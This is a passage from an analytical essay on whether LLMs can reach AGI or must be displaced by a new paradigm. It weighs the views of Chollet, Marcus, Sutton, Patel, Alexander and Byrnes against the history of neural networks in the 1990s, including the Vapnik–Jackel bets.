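Chollet's preferred alternative, which he thinks the field was missing, is to have a computer solve a puzzle by searching for a short program that turns the example inputs into the example outputs. The program would be built from a fixed set of basic operations, and one or two examples can be enough to find it. But there are too many possible programs to try them all. With 50 operations, there are 50^10, or nearly 10^17, programs of ten steps. Chollet would use deep learning to suggest likely next steps. If it narrowed each choice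 to three, only 3^10 = 59,049 programs would be left to try.

Patel told Chollet that friends who were optimistic about LLMs agreed scaling alone would not be enough, but thought developers could fairly easily add deliberate reasoning through reinforcement learning. Chollet replied that this was an empirical question, and that his intuition was that reasoning was the hard part. Six months later, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 87.5% on his puzzles in a very expensive configuration. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet calling the result "a surprising and important step-function increase" and saying that all intuition about AI capabilities would need to be updated.

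This fit the view of Patel's friends better than Chollet's. It doesn't prove that LLMs crowded out nothing of value, since nobody knows what other research directions would have produced. But the claim that LLMs are an exit from the road to AGI was clearer-cut in June 2024 than after o3, because the main approach turned out to be able to incorporate one of the missing pieces.

Gary Marcus tells a similar story about his own ideas in *Satya Nadella and the three stages of scientific truth* (2024), where he argues that good ideas are often "initially throttled". He cites a saying he attributes to Schopenhauer, that people first ridicule an idea, then oppose it, and finally treat it as self-evident. He says his 2022 claim that deep learning was hitting a wall has reached the third stage, because Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, had just said that scaling laws are empirical observations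 and not physical laws. Marcus says that investors bet hundreds of billions of dollars on the opposite assumption, largely excluding other approaches, and that "almost a half decade" was lost.

Nadella said that there was a debate about whether scaling had hit a wall, and that some scepticism was good because it would motivate innovation. He did not say that the sceptics were right, so his remarks support Marcus less than Marcus needs. The three stages are also a poor guide to which ideas are good, because people ridicule many bad ideas that never reach the third stage. To learn anything from the ridicule, we would need to know how often ridiculed ideas succeed, and Marcus gives only his own case.

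The revival offers less support for crowding out than sceptics might expect. Conferences and reviewers held neural networks back, but deep networks also lacked computing power, and more researchers in 1998 could not have produced the chips of 2012. The transformer is better evidence. Jones says it grew out of lunch conversations and scribbles on a whiteboard, with no pressure from managers. But it also came from inside Google while recurrent networks were standard, so their dominance did not stop a large company from developing a replacement. LeCun adds that many researchers had suspected recurrent networks would not go very far.

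### Sceptics who have been right before

Sutton thinks that LLMs are a dead end, although his essay *The Bitter Lesson* is a favourite of people who support scaling. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, Patel asked him what had surprised him over his career. Sutton said that he was content to be "out of sync with my field", perhaps for decades, because "occasionally I have been proved right in the past". He added that he reassures himself by looking at what thinkers in many fields have historically believed about the mind, and that he considers himself a classicist rather than a contrarian.

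He was more combative in the 2026 interview about Oak Lab. He said people used to take it for granted that all learning is continual, and only recently have researchers needed a special term for it. "I'm not weird," he said. "The field is weird." He also called LLMs an amazing scientific breakthrough in the use of language, but he put language at 20% or a quarter of intelligence and complained that the field treats it as the whole.

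Sutton does have a track record. He moved to the University of Alberta in 2003, during what he calls an AI winter, and built up reinforcement learning there. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, later used the method. He describes AlphaGo as largely a scaled-up version of TD-Gammon, an earlier program that learned backgammon by reinforcement learning.

Sutton's own word, "occasionally", is a fair guide to how much weight this should carry. If a researcher has rejected the majority view ten times and been right twice, that suggests about a one-in-five chance that he is right the next time. His view would still probably be wrong, but it may be much more likely to be right than his colleagues think. A real estimate for Sutton would need a list of all his dissents, including the forgotten ones, and no such list exists. There is also a selection effect, because interviewers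 seek out the dissenters who were proved right and rarely interview the others.

Hinton's doubts about backpropagation show how little even an excellent record can settle about a method's future. In September 2017 he told the news site Axios that his view of backpropagation was "throw it all away and start again", and that the future depended on "some graduate student who is deeply suspicious of everything I have said". According to the American university WPI, he doubted that backpropagation was enough like the brain to keep advancing the technology. Slashdot's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Says We Need To Start Over* (2017) notes that other scientists at the same conference thought it would remain central. A few months later, Marcus used the line about the graduate student as an epigraph to *Deep Learning*, a critique of the field, alongside a December 2017 remark by Chollet that deep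 learning had already reached diminishing returns on most of the problems it had transformed, such as vision and speech.

Three years later, Hinton instead predicted that deep learning "is going to be able to do everything", though he said it would need quite a few conceptual breakthroughs like the transformer, in an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *AI Godfather Geoff Hinton*. Sara Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that by 2023 he had also changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence and was warning of existential dangers.

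Hinton's views have changed, so anyone who trusts him because he was right about neural networks has to choose which year's view to trust. His 2017 remark remains the most radical forecast of displacement by any leading figure in the field, because it was about the learning procedure itself, and it has not come true. Developers still train LLMs with backpropagation, and both JEPA and the methods Sutton now favours also use neural networks. LeCun and Hinton shared the Turing Award for the same work but now disagree about where it leads, so readers have to judge between them by their reasons rather than their record.

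### Learning from text and learning from experience

Sutton's reason is that an LLM learns to predict what a person would say next, which he argues is different from learning to predict what will happen in the world after an action. Someone who expects one thing and sees another can learn from the surprise. An LLM in use gets no such correction, because its weights stay fixed after training and because the task of imitating text, unlike the reward in reinforcement learning, doesn't define the right thing to say.

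He and Javed add the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any system in it, partly because it contains many other such systems. If so, no training set can cover everything, and a useful system has to keep learning about the small part of the world it finds itself in. A new employee, for example, becomes valuable by learning the habits of particular clients, which nobody could have taught in advance. Sutton calls using artificially generated training data "a big mistake" for the same reason, since people have to decide what the data should contain. When an interviewer pointed to self-driving car companies that train mostly in simulation, Javed replied that engineers had to correct the simulation whenever it failed to match the road.

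Sutton applies *The Bitter Lesson* to LLMs to forecast their displacement. They are a good example of the lesson because they use enormous computation, but they may also become a cautionary one because they depend on human knowledge and the internet's supply of text is finite. Systems that learn from their own experience could then overtake them.

Oak Lab's plan begins with the problem that a network trained on something new tends to lose what it knew before. Sutton would give each weight its own step size, so that the update for weight i becomes

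wᵢ − ηᵢ·∂E/∂wᵢ

and the system would also learn the step sizes. Most of them would be tiny, which would protect old knowledge, while a few weights would change quickly. He would combine this with continual backpropagation, which keeps adding new units with random weights throughout the network's life. Ordinary training uses random weights only at the start, and he says that the variety they provide eventually runs out. Javed thinks that developers could use these methods for LLMs, but only by training a new model from scratch.

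Patel's main objection is that learning from text and learning from experience can be combined. In the interview, he asked why an LLM could not be the starting point for learning from experience. Sutton replied that in every past case people could have started with human knowledge and then added the scalable method, but that in practice this had always turned out badly. He speculated that people become psychologically locked in to the human-knowledge approach.

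Patel developed the objection a few days later in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*. He borrowed Sutskever's comparison of training text to fossil fuels, which will run out, but without which nobody could have gone from the water wheels of 1800 to solar panels. He also pointed out that developers had used reinforcement learning to train models to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where answers are right or wrong regardless of what people would have said. This training, he noted, could not have succeeded without a model that had first learned from human text.

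Patel and Sutton can both cite the history of Go. The original AlphaGo learned first from human games and was already better than any person. Its successor AlphaZero learned only by playing itself and was better still. Patel can point out that starting from human data did not prevent superhuman performance, while for Sutton the same history shows that learning without human data eventually performs better. Go may be a misleading model, though, because its rules are simple and exact enough for a program to play itself millions of times, and nothing comparable exists for running a company or treating a patient.

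Patel objects to Sutton's case but accepts several parts of it. He agrees that LLMs do not learn while in use, that they need far too much data, and that this data can run out. He points out that when a model receives only a pass or a fail at the end of a task, it learns at most one bit from the result, even if the attempt ran to tens of thousands of tokens. He thinks developers may find ways to add continual learning to LLMs, but is "genuinely agnostic" about how well these will work. He also expects that if LLMs reach AGI first, the systems they build to succeed them will almost certainly follow Sutton's vision.

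Oak Lab has meanwhile moved somewhat closer to Patel's position. In the 2026 interview, Javed said that developers could do as much training in advance as they liked, and that the disagreement was about models that stop learning afterwards. Sutton said that prior knowledge and learning should work together, although in practice they had been in conflict. Patel and Sutton still disagree, mostly about the order of events. Patel thinks LLMs could be the route to the first AGI even if something else later replaces them, while Sutton thinks they are the wrong place to start. If Patel is right, LLMs will still be displaced, but too late to show that scaling them was a mistake.

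### Rival successors

People who expect displacement disagree about what will replace current methods. LeCun wants world models that predict in an abstract representation, Sutton wants agents that learn continually from reward, and Chollet wants program search guided by deep learning. Marcus still expects part of the solution to be symbol manipulation, in which programs apply explicit rules to symbols. That puts him at odds with Sutton, who says general methods of search and learning have "totally won" against systems built on human knowledge.

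Their disagreement lowers the odds for each candidate but not necessarily the odds of displacement. If each of the four had a 10% chance of overtaking LLMs within some period, and the chances were independent, the probability that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. The true chances are not independent, because all four could fail for the same reason, for example if LLM developers keep adopting whatever works, as they did with reinforcement learning.

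## Whether a change of method inside deep learning counts as a new paradigm

When LLM developers adopt a new training idea, a sceptic can call the result a new paradigm and a supporter of scaling can call it an improvement to the old one, without either being wrong about the facts of the system. Much of the disagreement over whether AGI needs a new paradigm comes from people using "paradigm" for changes of very different sizes.

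### Kuhn's idea and three levels of change

Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, popularised the word "paradigm" with *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). *Paradigms and theory choice in AI* summarises Kuhn's paradigms as the theories, tools and assumptions that govern progress in a discipline. A paradigm gives scientists puzzles and the means of solving them. Kuhn called work within a paradigm normal science. Scientists usually work this way until results that do not fit accumulate and some of them try a different paradigm.

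Rival camps may also disagree about what needs explaining. *Book Review* (2019), a post on Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, gives the example of substances that gain weight when they burn. Lavoisier could explain the gain as oxygen taken from the air. Most chemists of the previous century had not thought it needed explaining, since they saw no reason a reaction couldn't change a substance's weight as well as its colour.

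The decline of support vector machines partly fits this pattern. The reviewers who rejected LeCun's paper around 2012 objected that it gave no insight into how to design a vision system, which high accuracy could not remedy. A few years later, most of the field wanted accuracy on a large test. Kuhn's account applies only loosely, however, because he wrote about theories of nature, whereas learning methods are tools that engineers can run on the same test or combine.

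In AI, people apply the word to changes at three levels:

- The learning method is the way a system gets its abilities from data. For LLMs it is a neural network trained by gradient descent, the usual name for adjusting the weights in small steps to reduce the error.
- The architecture is the pattern of connections between the units. Convolutional networks, recurrent networks and transformers are different architectures.
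- The training recipe is the series of tasks on which developers train the network. For an LLM it may be text prediction alone, or text prediction followed by reinforcement learning on problems that call for long written-out reasoning.

Four changes, three that have happened and one that LeCun proposes, look different at each level.

| Change | Learning method | Architecture | Training recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
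| Support vector machines to deep networks, from 2012 | New to most of the field | Convolutional networks, in use since the 1990s | One procedure learns the features and the classification together |
| Recurrent networks to transformers, from 2017 | Same | New | Much the same, since either can learn to predict text |
| Text prediction alone to reasoning models, from late 2024 | Same | Same | New: reinforcement learning on checkable problems, and long reasoning before the answer |
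| LLMs to world models, as LeCun proposes | Same | Partly new: an encoder and a predictor, either of which can be a transformer | New: predicting a description of what happens next, including after an action |

Only the 2012 change altered the learning method. A sceptic who expects world models to replace LLMs is therefore predicting a change more like the arrival of the transformer than the fall of support vector machines. That is still a significant prediction, because the transformer changed only the architecture and yet made the recurrent network work of people like Jones's colleagues irrelevant.

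According to The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own*, a March 2026 paper by LeCun, Emmanuel Dupoux and Jitendra Malik divides learning into observation and action. It classes GPT's text prediction as learning by observation, along with vision models that learn from images. The researchers want to combine the two kinds of learning and add a controller to manage them, so that a system can keep adapting after release without engineers rebuilding it. Much of their proposal concerns when a network learns and what it learns from.

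The neural network revival is a better precedent for the proposals of Marcus and Chollet than for a change of method inside deep learning, because explicit rules or a search through programs would replace or supplement the learning method itself.

### An old method at a larger scale

The first row of the table compares deep networks with the method that most researchers used in 2011. If it compared AlexNet with LeCun's networks of the 1990s instead, almost every column would read "same". Both were convolutional networks that learned from labelled images by backpropagation, and apart from a few refinements such as dropout, the main difference was size.

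Neural networks were older than the support vector machine with kernels, which dates from the early 1990s. So the revival was the return of an old learning method at a larger scale, and people on both sides can describe it accurately while drawing opposite lessons. Someone working on support vector machines saw an outside method displace the dominant one, while LeCun saw a method he had used for two decades begin to work much better when he and others could scale it.

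Scale explains less of what came afterwards. Rothschild (2026) argues in *The New Associationism*, a paper on what AI suggests about human learning, that faster hardware and larger data sets would have achieved little without some conceptual work. Supervised learning, in which a system compares its guess with a correct answer and adjusts itself, looks like a narrow technique that needs people to label examples, but researchers found ways to turn very different problems into that form. In text prediction, for instance, the next word of any existing document serves as the correct answer, so nobody has to label anything. Game-playing programs need more elaborate calculations to produce a target for each guess, but Rothschild thinks the core mechanism is the same.

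He also describes deep learning as the newest version of connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with neural networks that its proponents were already promoting in the mid-1980s. On that description, there has been a single paradigm for about forty years. He says the successes depended on architectures that earlier theorists had not imagined, as well as on scaling.

### What reasoning models vindicate

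In early 2025, Marcus claimed in *Five ways in which the last 3 months* that events had borne out his 2022 essay "Deep learning is hitting a wall". He had argued there that adding data and computing power to existing LLMs would not produce AGI, and that developers would need other techniques. The reasoning models o1, from OpenAI, and R1, from DeepSeek, used other techniques. Marcus took the need for them as support for his argument, even if the new models were improving for the time being.

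Others count the same reasoning models as a success for deep learning. Rothschild lists Mathematical Olympiad problems among the things that connectionist systems can now do, and says that connectionism's opponents "seemed to have backed the wrong horse". Reasoning models are transformers trained by gradient descent.

The title of Marcus's essay names a learning method, but he defends a claim about a training recipe. The learning method did not hit a wall in the years he discusses. His case about the recipe is much stronger, since developers added reinforcement learning to text prediction and got large gains in coding and mathematics. But this does not show that they needed it. It may have been a cheaper way to improve a model than another tenfold increase in text-prediction training.

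Marcus had also recommended neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit rules, and he counts R1 as a step in that direction because its developers used a "rule-based reward system" to check some answers. That seems a weak reason, since the rules are used to score the model's answers during training and the network still has to find the solutions without them.

Kuhn's account makes this sort of stalemate unsurprising. Slate Star Codex describes how astronomers tested whether the Earth moves by looking for a yearly shift in the positions of the stars, and found none. Supporters of a stationary Earth took this as confirmation. Copernicans decided that the stars must be enormously far away, which looked like an excuse but turned out to be true. An explanation adjusted to fit a result can be correct, but that result is then poor evidence for it.

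It would be fairer to judge the dispute by what each side would have had to predict before the first reasoning models appeared in late 2024. "Developers will need new techniques" is too easy a prediction, because they always add some, as Krizhevsky's team did in 2012. Marcus would have had to name an ability that text prediction alone would not reach at some stated scale, and say which addition would supply it. Reasoning models count against him if he meant explicit rules inside the system. They count for him if he meant anything other than more text and more computation, but that is a much weaker prediction than his title suggests.

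He admits that he did not anticipate in the essay how well a system such as OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches for sources and writes reports, might work. He also says that in 2022 he was agnostic about how many more leaps there would be. This is candid, but it makes the essay compatible with almost any number of them.

Supporters of scaling had a similar choice. Anyone who expected larger and larger text predictors to be enough, as the strong form of Gwern's scaling hypothesis implied, did not foresee how progress went. Patel's optimistic friends and Aschenbrenner did better, because they had expected new training methods before o1 appeared. They bet that deep learning would survive the change, and it did. But that bet also needs a limit. If every idea that developers add to a neural network counts as a success for deep learning, only a system without a neural network could prove the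 supporters wrong, and hardly anyone expects AGI to come from such a system.

### Why a new paradigm might not mean a delay

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that AGI could arrive soon even if LLMs never become AGI and a new paradigm is needed. He asks how much of the present approach AGI would share, and draws a family tree whose branching points include neural networks in the 1950s, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017 and long reasoning in 2024. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. As he reads them, LeCun would go back only as far as the branch before LLMs, while Marcus expects deep learning to be combined with something else.

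Alexander then estimates the wait using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. His figures fit a simple formula. If the last advance of a given size came a years ago, the chance that the next one is more than t years away is

a / (a + t)

The chance that no new advance comes within t years is one half when t = a and three quarters when t = a/3, so there is a 25% chance that the next advance comes within a/3 years. The transformer is nine years old, which gives three years, and deep learning, on his dating, is sixteen years old, which gives a little over five. He says that even someone who thinks AGI needs another advance of that size should put a 25% chance on that advance arriving in the next three to five years. He suspects it will come sooner than the rule implies, because the number of AI researchers has grown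 so quickly and AI systems may soon contribute to the research.

The estimate depends heavily on the starting date. Modern deep learning became dominant after 2010, but its learning method was popular by 1986. Counting from 1986, the formula takes more than thirteen years to reach a 25% chance of a new paradigm. Counting from 2024, it gives a 25% chance of a change in training recipe on the scale of reasoning models within eight months. People disagree about which level has to change, and that has to be decided before the formula can be used.

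The formula also doesn't account for whether the next big advance would be the missing one. If there were an even chance that it was, Alexander's 25% would fall to about 12%. That is still far too high to dismiss, so he is right on his main point, which is that people shouldn't treat "AGI needs a new paradigm" as a reason to stop worrying.

He also thinks that leading laboratories will not risk much on alternatives while scaling LLMs keeps improving results. If scaling stopped working, he expects they would spend a few months trying proposals they already had, and progress would resume from where it had stopped. His best forecast is therefore to extend the present trend, whether or not LLMs can reach AGI.

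The 1990s are an awkward case for this. When progress with neural networks stalled, an approach that would eventually work certainly existed, since LeCun and others were using it. The field still took more than a decade to recover, because nobody had enough computation or labelled data to show what the approach could do. Alexander replies that the hardware now exists. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but he thinks developers spent most of that time scaling up and would not have to do so again. A comment under *Foom and Doom 1*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, estimated that 3 × 10²³ operations, perhaps roughly what a human brain performs in a lifetime, now cost about $200,000.

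That removes the obstacle of the 1990s but suggests a different one. If a lifetime's worth of computation is so cheap and nobody has built a machine that learns as a person does, the missing part is probably an idea. Laboratories can move computing power to a new project within weeks, but they can't be sure of finding the right idea even in months. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten also pointed out that the companies are already racing to AGI and presumably trying every avenue. If so, they have less effort in reserve than Alexander supposes.

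### Whether an LLM can become a system that keeps learning

Alexander's trend line depends on a successor being able to start roughly where LLMs stop. Byrnes's *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* gives a reason to doubt this. Continual learning, which Sutton also wants, means that a system keeps changing its weights as it gains experience. An LLM trained to imitate text has to reproduce, with fixed weights, the behaviour of people who were learning the whole time. Byrnes thinks this is impossible in practice.

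Byrnes illustrates this with a thought experiment. Developers train an LLM on text without any linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, or anything that depends on it. They then put a linear algebra textbook in its context window, the text a model can take into account while it answers. Byrnes predicts that the model could not solve hard problems that go beyond the book.

To produce each word, an LLM passes its input through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can build only on the ones before it. The concepts in linear algebra also build on one another. Nobody can understand eigenvectors, for example, without understanding matrix multiplication. If understanding a linear algebra textbook takes more sequential steps than the layers allow in a single pass, the book stays unintelligible to the model. A person would take weeks to read the same book, but what she learned one day would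 have changed her brain by the next.

A commenter replied that a model can write notes to itself. A model with L layers that writes T words of reasoning gets T × L sequential steps instead of L, so 100 layers and 1,000 words would give 100,000 steps. The commenter added that reinforcement learning could teach the model to write explanations that its own early layers could absorb quickly. Byrnes answered that the notes only make the textbook longer. Each new pass starts with the same weights and the same 100 layers, and has to make sense of all the text again "with fresh eyes".

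The multiplication is correct, so the argument depends on how much understanding written words can convey. Byrnes acknowledges that nobody has run the experiment. He points to indirect evidence, such as the billions of dollars that companies spend each year on training data and the trouble LLMs have with unusual private software. Those facts fit his theory, but they would also fit a weaker one in which models learn new concepts from their context slowly and badly. The commenter agreed that today's models would fail the test and argued only that further scaling might change this. He also doubted that automating AI research would require learning as deep as inventing linear algebra.

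The laboratories' main bet conflicts with Byrnes's view. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel describes it as training models on millions of tasks with checkable results, in the hope that general problem-solving skill will follow. Supporters question whether a model needs to change its weights if developers could fit an employee's first six months of experience into its context window. *Prosaic Continual Learning* makes the more modest argument that models are getting better at using notes and stored memories, and that this will be quite useful over 2026 and 2027.

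Researchers have also started to change the weights directly. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher is given a task together with an expert's demonstration, while the student is given only the task. Training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's, so that the model learns to do without the demonstration what it could already do with it. Another commenter on Byrnes's post mentioned a method from Sakana AI that generates a small update to the weights straight from a document. Byrnes said this was not what he meant by real continual learning.

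He accepts that code which kept collecting data and retraining an LLM might count as continual learning, but says the learning would then come from that code and not from imitation. He also believes that developers cannot turn LLM training into such a system, though his post does not argue for this. If they did, it would be a large change to the training recipe, because they would no longer finish training a model before releasing it, but they would still train it by gradient descent.

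People inside the AI companies disagree about how hard continual learning will be to achieve. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Sutskever considers its absence a major barrier. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said there is some evidence that the problem is not as difficult as it seems. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, predicted that someone would solve it "in a satisfying way" during 2026. Unlike most claims in this dispute, his forecast has a date, though people could disagree about what counts as "satisfying".

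In *Foom and Doom 1*, Byrnes treats brain-like AGI as a different paradigm from LLMs and expects most of the work on it to come before it is relevant at all. If he is right about all of this, progress might not continue from where LLMs stop, and the trend in LLMs would be little help in predicting when brain-like AGI will arrive. A commenter on the post objected that developers could mix the new method with imitation of human text, which would make the transition smoother.

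The history of neural networks gives this objection some support. AlexNet started from random weights, with nothing carried over from the support vector machines it competed against, and beat them after less than a week of training, because the labelled images were available to any method. The text that trains LLMs would be available to a successor too. Starting again from random weights might therefore take a laboratory months of computation, and Byrnes's argument implies a long delay only if researchers also take a long time to find the right learning algorithm.

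## Whether today's reasons for expecting limits resemble those of the 1990s

How much to discount a prediction that AI will hit a wall depends on the reasons for it, so a comparison with the 1990s has to cover the reasons given in both periods. Researchers who gave up on neural networks had several technical objections, most of them sensible given the evidence they had. The objections to LLMs are mostly different, and they concern a method that can already do a great deal.

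### The old objections

Many researchers expected training to get stuck. Because backpropagation works by small steps, it can stop at a setting that no small change improves, even when a much better one exists. In their course slides *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues list this problem and ask whether researchers should "retreat" to models that avoid it, like the support vector machine.

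More computing power largely resolved this objection. In a 2014 Reddit Q&A, collected in FastML's *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA*, LeCun accepted that finding good weights for a smallish network might be as hard as breaking RSA, a widely used encryption code. But he thought the hard cases were artificial, like a golf course that is flat except for one tiny hole, and that people could avoid them by making the network much larger than the task required. A larger network has many settings that are about equally good, and training easily finds one of them. It may also memorise its examples, which techniques like dropout help prevent.

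Another objection was that error signals fade in deep networks. The slope of the error with respect to a weight in an early layer is a product with roughly one factor for each later layer. If every factor is 0.5, ten layers multiply the slope by 0.5¹⁰, or about a thousandth, so the early layers hardly learn. In *The ups and downs of back propagation*, a 2012 lecture, Hinton said this happened because the initial weights were typically too small.

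New techniques overcame one of the 1990s reasons for expecting limits, the difficulty of training networks with many layers. Researchers chose better starting weights and replaced S-shaped functions, which are nearly flat at both ends, with max(0, z), whose slope is exactly 1 whenever z is positive. In 2015 researchers at Microsoft added connections that skip over layers, so that a group of layers outputs x + g(x) instead of g(x). The slope of the output is then 1 + g′(x), which stays near 1 when g changes slowly. LeCun told Tom Mitchell on *Machine Learning*, a podcast about the field's history, that this simple idea let people stack dozens or even hundreds of layers.

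Theory also seemed to make depth unnecessary, because a network with only one hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output) can represent practically any rule if that layer is large enough. In *Statistical Mechanics of Support Vector Networks*, Dietrich, Opper and Sompolinsky agreed that large networks could do this, but thought such networks had practical and theoretical disadvantages that support vector machines seemed to avoid.

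The mathematics is correct, but a "large enough" layer can be very large. Suppose a program has to report whether an odd number of 20 switches are on. If each unit in a single layer recognises one setting of the switches, the layer needs 2¹⁹ = 524,288 units, one for every setting with an odd number on. A program that takes the switches in turn and updates its answer needs only 19 steps. Smaller single layers can also solve this puzzle, but training would have to find them. LeCun made a similar complaint about support vector machines, which he called "glorified template matching" because they compare each new input with stored training examples. Researchers needed both scale and the new techniques to show that depth was useful.

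The last objection was that other methods did as well or better on the data sets of the time, with less trouble. Hinton recalled that support vector machines took less expertise, gave repeatable results and had a much better theory. Slides for a University of Toronto talk also say that in the 1990s other methods worked better on modest-sized data sets.

LeCun disputes part of this, saying that convolutional networks always held the record on MNIST and that support vector machines without hand-designed features were far behind on harder images such as faces. But he admits that his networks' results on the standard vision benchmarks were "OK but not great". He attributes this to very small training sets, which would mean that more data answered the objection.

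Hinton thinks the objection was right about one family of problems. In 2012 he still recommended support vector machines for typical statistical problems, which have fewer than 100 measurements per example, a lot of noise and a fairly simple pattern. An image has far more measurements and a pattern too complicated for any simple model. Researchers went wrong when they assumed that what held for the first kind of problem also held for the second.

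### More computing power or better techniques

People disagree about how much of the revival scale and technique each explain. In his lecture, Hinton blamed computers that were thousands of times too slow, labelled data sets that were hundreds of times too small, and networks that were too small and badly initialised. Another of his lists, in lecture slides from the University of Waterloo, has the computers millions of times too slow and the data sets thousands of times too small. It also includes initialising the weights "in a stupid way" and using the wrong function f. The multiples in the two lists are too far apart to be measurements, but both lists include problems of scale and technique.

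If scale explains most of the revival, the networks of the 1990s lacked little besides scale, though nobody could see that at the time. The failures of today's LLMs would then be weak evidence of what a larger one could not do, as supporters of scaling say.

If new techniques explain most of the revival, the sceptics of the 1990s were right that networks trained with the methods of the time would not become good, however large they were. This supports the view that the current approach has a limit, but also the expectation that researchers will find what is missing, since they found several missing techniques between 2006 and 2015. It also gives reason to doubt anyone who claims to know what the missing technique will be. LeCun, Hinton and Bengio understood neural networks as well as anybody, yet for years they believed that deep networks needed unsupervised pre-training. LeCun told Mitchell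 that it was a surprise to find the networks could do without it.

### The Vapnik and Jackel bets

Nobody answered the objection that neural networks had a poor theory. In 1995, Larry Jackel, who headed LeCun's research group at Bell Labs, made two bets about it with Vladimir Vapnik, the leading proponent of support vector machines. Hinton described the terms in his lecture.

Jackel bet that by 2000 people would have a theory, with clear conditions and bounds, of why big neural networks trained with backpropagation worked well on large data sets. Vapnik bet that they wouldn't, and added that he would still win if he worked out the theory himself. He also bet that by 2005 nobody would be using big neural networks of that kind.

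Jackel lost the first bet because the theory did not arrive by 2000, and Vapnik lost the second because people were still using the networks in 2005. Banks had been reading cheques with them, and Simard and colleagues had set their MNIST record in 2003. Vapnik was closer to the truth about his colleagues, most of whom had given up on backpropagation by the late 1990s.

The kind of theory at issue measures how flexible a method is. Its VC dimension d, named after Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of examples that the method can fit whatever labels they carry. A more flexible method needs more data before good results on the training examples guarantee good results on new ones. According to one standard formula, the smallest amount of data that could be enough is

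d / (320ε²)

where ε is the error one is willing to accept. For a digit reader with d = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is about three examples. *Generalization in Neural Networks* (2022), a survey, compares this minimum with the amount of data that guarantees success. For well-known networks the guarantee needs roughly a million times as much. By that ratio the digit reader needs somewhere between three examples and three million, which is no help to anyone deciding whether to build one.

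There were signs of this before the bets. *Can Neural Networks Do Better than the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Bounds?* describes experiments from 1990 that measured how well networks did on new examples after learning simple functions. The bound describes the worst case, in which the error falls in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. In some of the experiments the error fell exponentially with m, which is much faster, while in others it followed 1/m.

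The bounds for support vector machines were not much better. LeCun said in 2014 that all such bounds, including these, were "terrible and useless in practice", and that everyone sensible chose between methods by testing them on held-back data. He told Mitchell that it was "completely wrong methodologically" to drop a method that works better because the theory doesn't cover it. He had a stake in the matter, but the statistician Leo Breiman (1995) made a similar complaint in the year of the bets. After forty years in a field he described as "plagued with theory", he wrote that prestige had gone to mathematical models and theorems "no matter how irrelevant".

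Hinton concluded that the limitation on big networks had been practical, not theoretical. The lack of a theory was poor evidence of a limit, and Jackel's faith that a theory would soon arrive was no better founded. LeCun's forecast that LLMs will lose their central place by 2030 has the same form as Vapnik's second bet. Vapnik lost because people were still using neural networks, even though most researchers had stopped working on them.

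### Four kinds of wall claim

Today's sceptics rarely base their case on a lack of theory. Their claims that AI faces limits fall into four types, and one person may make several of them.

- **Shrinking returns.** Each further improvement needs a bigger increase in data and computation than the last, so progress will slow to a crawl.
- **Exhausted data.** Developers have already used most of the good text.
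- **Cost.** Further progress is technically possible, but nobody will be able to pay for it.
- **Out of reach in principle.** LLMs will never acquire some ability, such as reliable planning, however much developers scale them.

The claim about shrinking returns has no real counterpart in the 1990s. Researchers then thought neural networks had stopped getting better on hard problems, whereas LLMs improve at a measured rate, and the current debate is about what happens as each further improvement gets more expensive.

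The claims about data and cost resemble two of Hinton's "real reasons", the shortages of labelled data and computing power. Those shortages ended, which is a reason to doubt that today's limits will last. But they ended with outside help, from ImageNet's labelled photographs and chips made for gaming. Developers of LLMs have already collected most of the public text and are buying chips on an enormous scale, so they can't expect a similar windfall.

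Of today's reasons for expecting limits, the claim that something is out of reach in principle most resembles the old verdict on neural networks. Its value depends on whether anyone has an argument that applies to larger systems as well as current ones.

### Marcus's prediction of March 2022

Marcus made several of these claims together in Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022). He wrote that scaling deep learning was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns", and gave three main reasons. First, the scaling laws that OpenAI's researchers had found described how well a model predicted words, which Marcus did not think amounted to comprehension. Second, the laws were "mere observations" that might stop holding, as Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer chips, arguably had. Third, research on models larger than GPT-3 suggested that scaling was already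 faltering on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

Marcus illustrated the reasoning problem with a test that he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had given GPT-3. The model had to continue a story about a thirsty person who pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, and it wrote that the person drinks it and is now dead. He also cited a contest at the end of 2021 to build programs that play NetHack, which generates a new dungeon for each game. A program of hand-written rules beat the best deep-learning entry by a score of three to one. Marcus thought this showed that neural networks handle cases close to their training data well and often fail on new ones.

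Marcus's essay opens by criticizing a 2016 forecast by Hinton, who said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would be better at reading scans within five years. Six years later, Marcus wrote, deep learning had not replaced a single radiologist.

Marcus's suggestion that returns were already diminishing was premature. OpenAI showed GPT-4 to Bill Gates in August 2022, five months after the essay appeared, and Marcus later considered GPT-4 a huge, across-the-board advance. His inference from the fruit juice and NetHack examples was also the kind that had failed in the 1990s, because it used the weaknesses of existing systems to predict those of larger ones.

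He was right that scaling laws are only observations. But the same is true of many trends that last for decades, and it doesn't help predict when a trend will end. His point is also about missing theory, and the 1995 bets are a reason not to rely on missing theory as evidence for or against limits.

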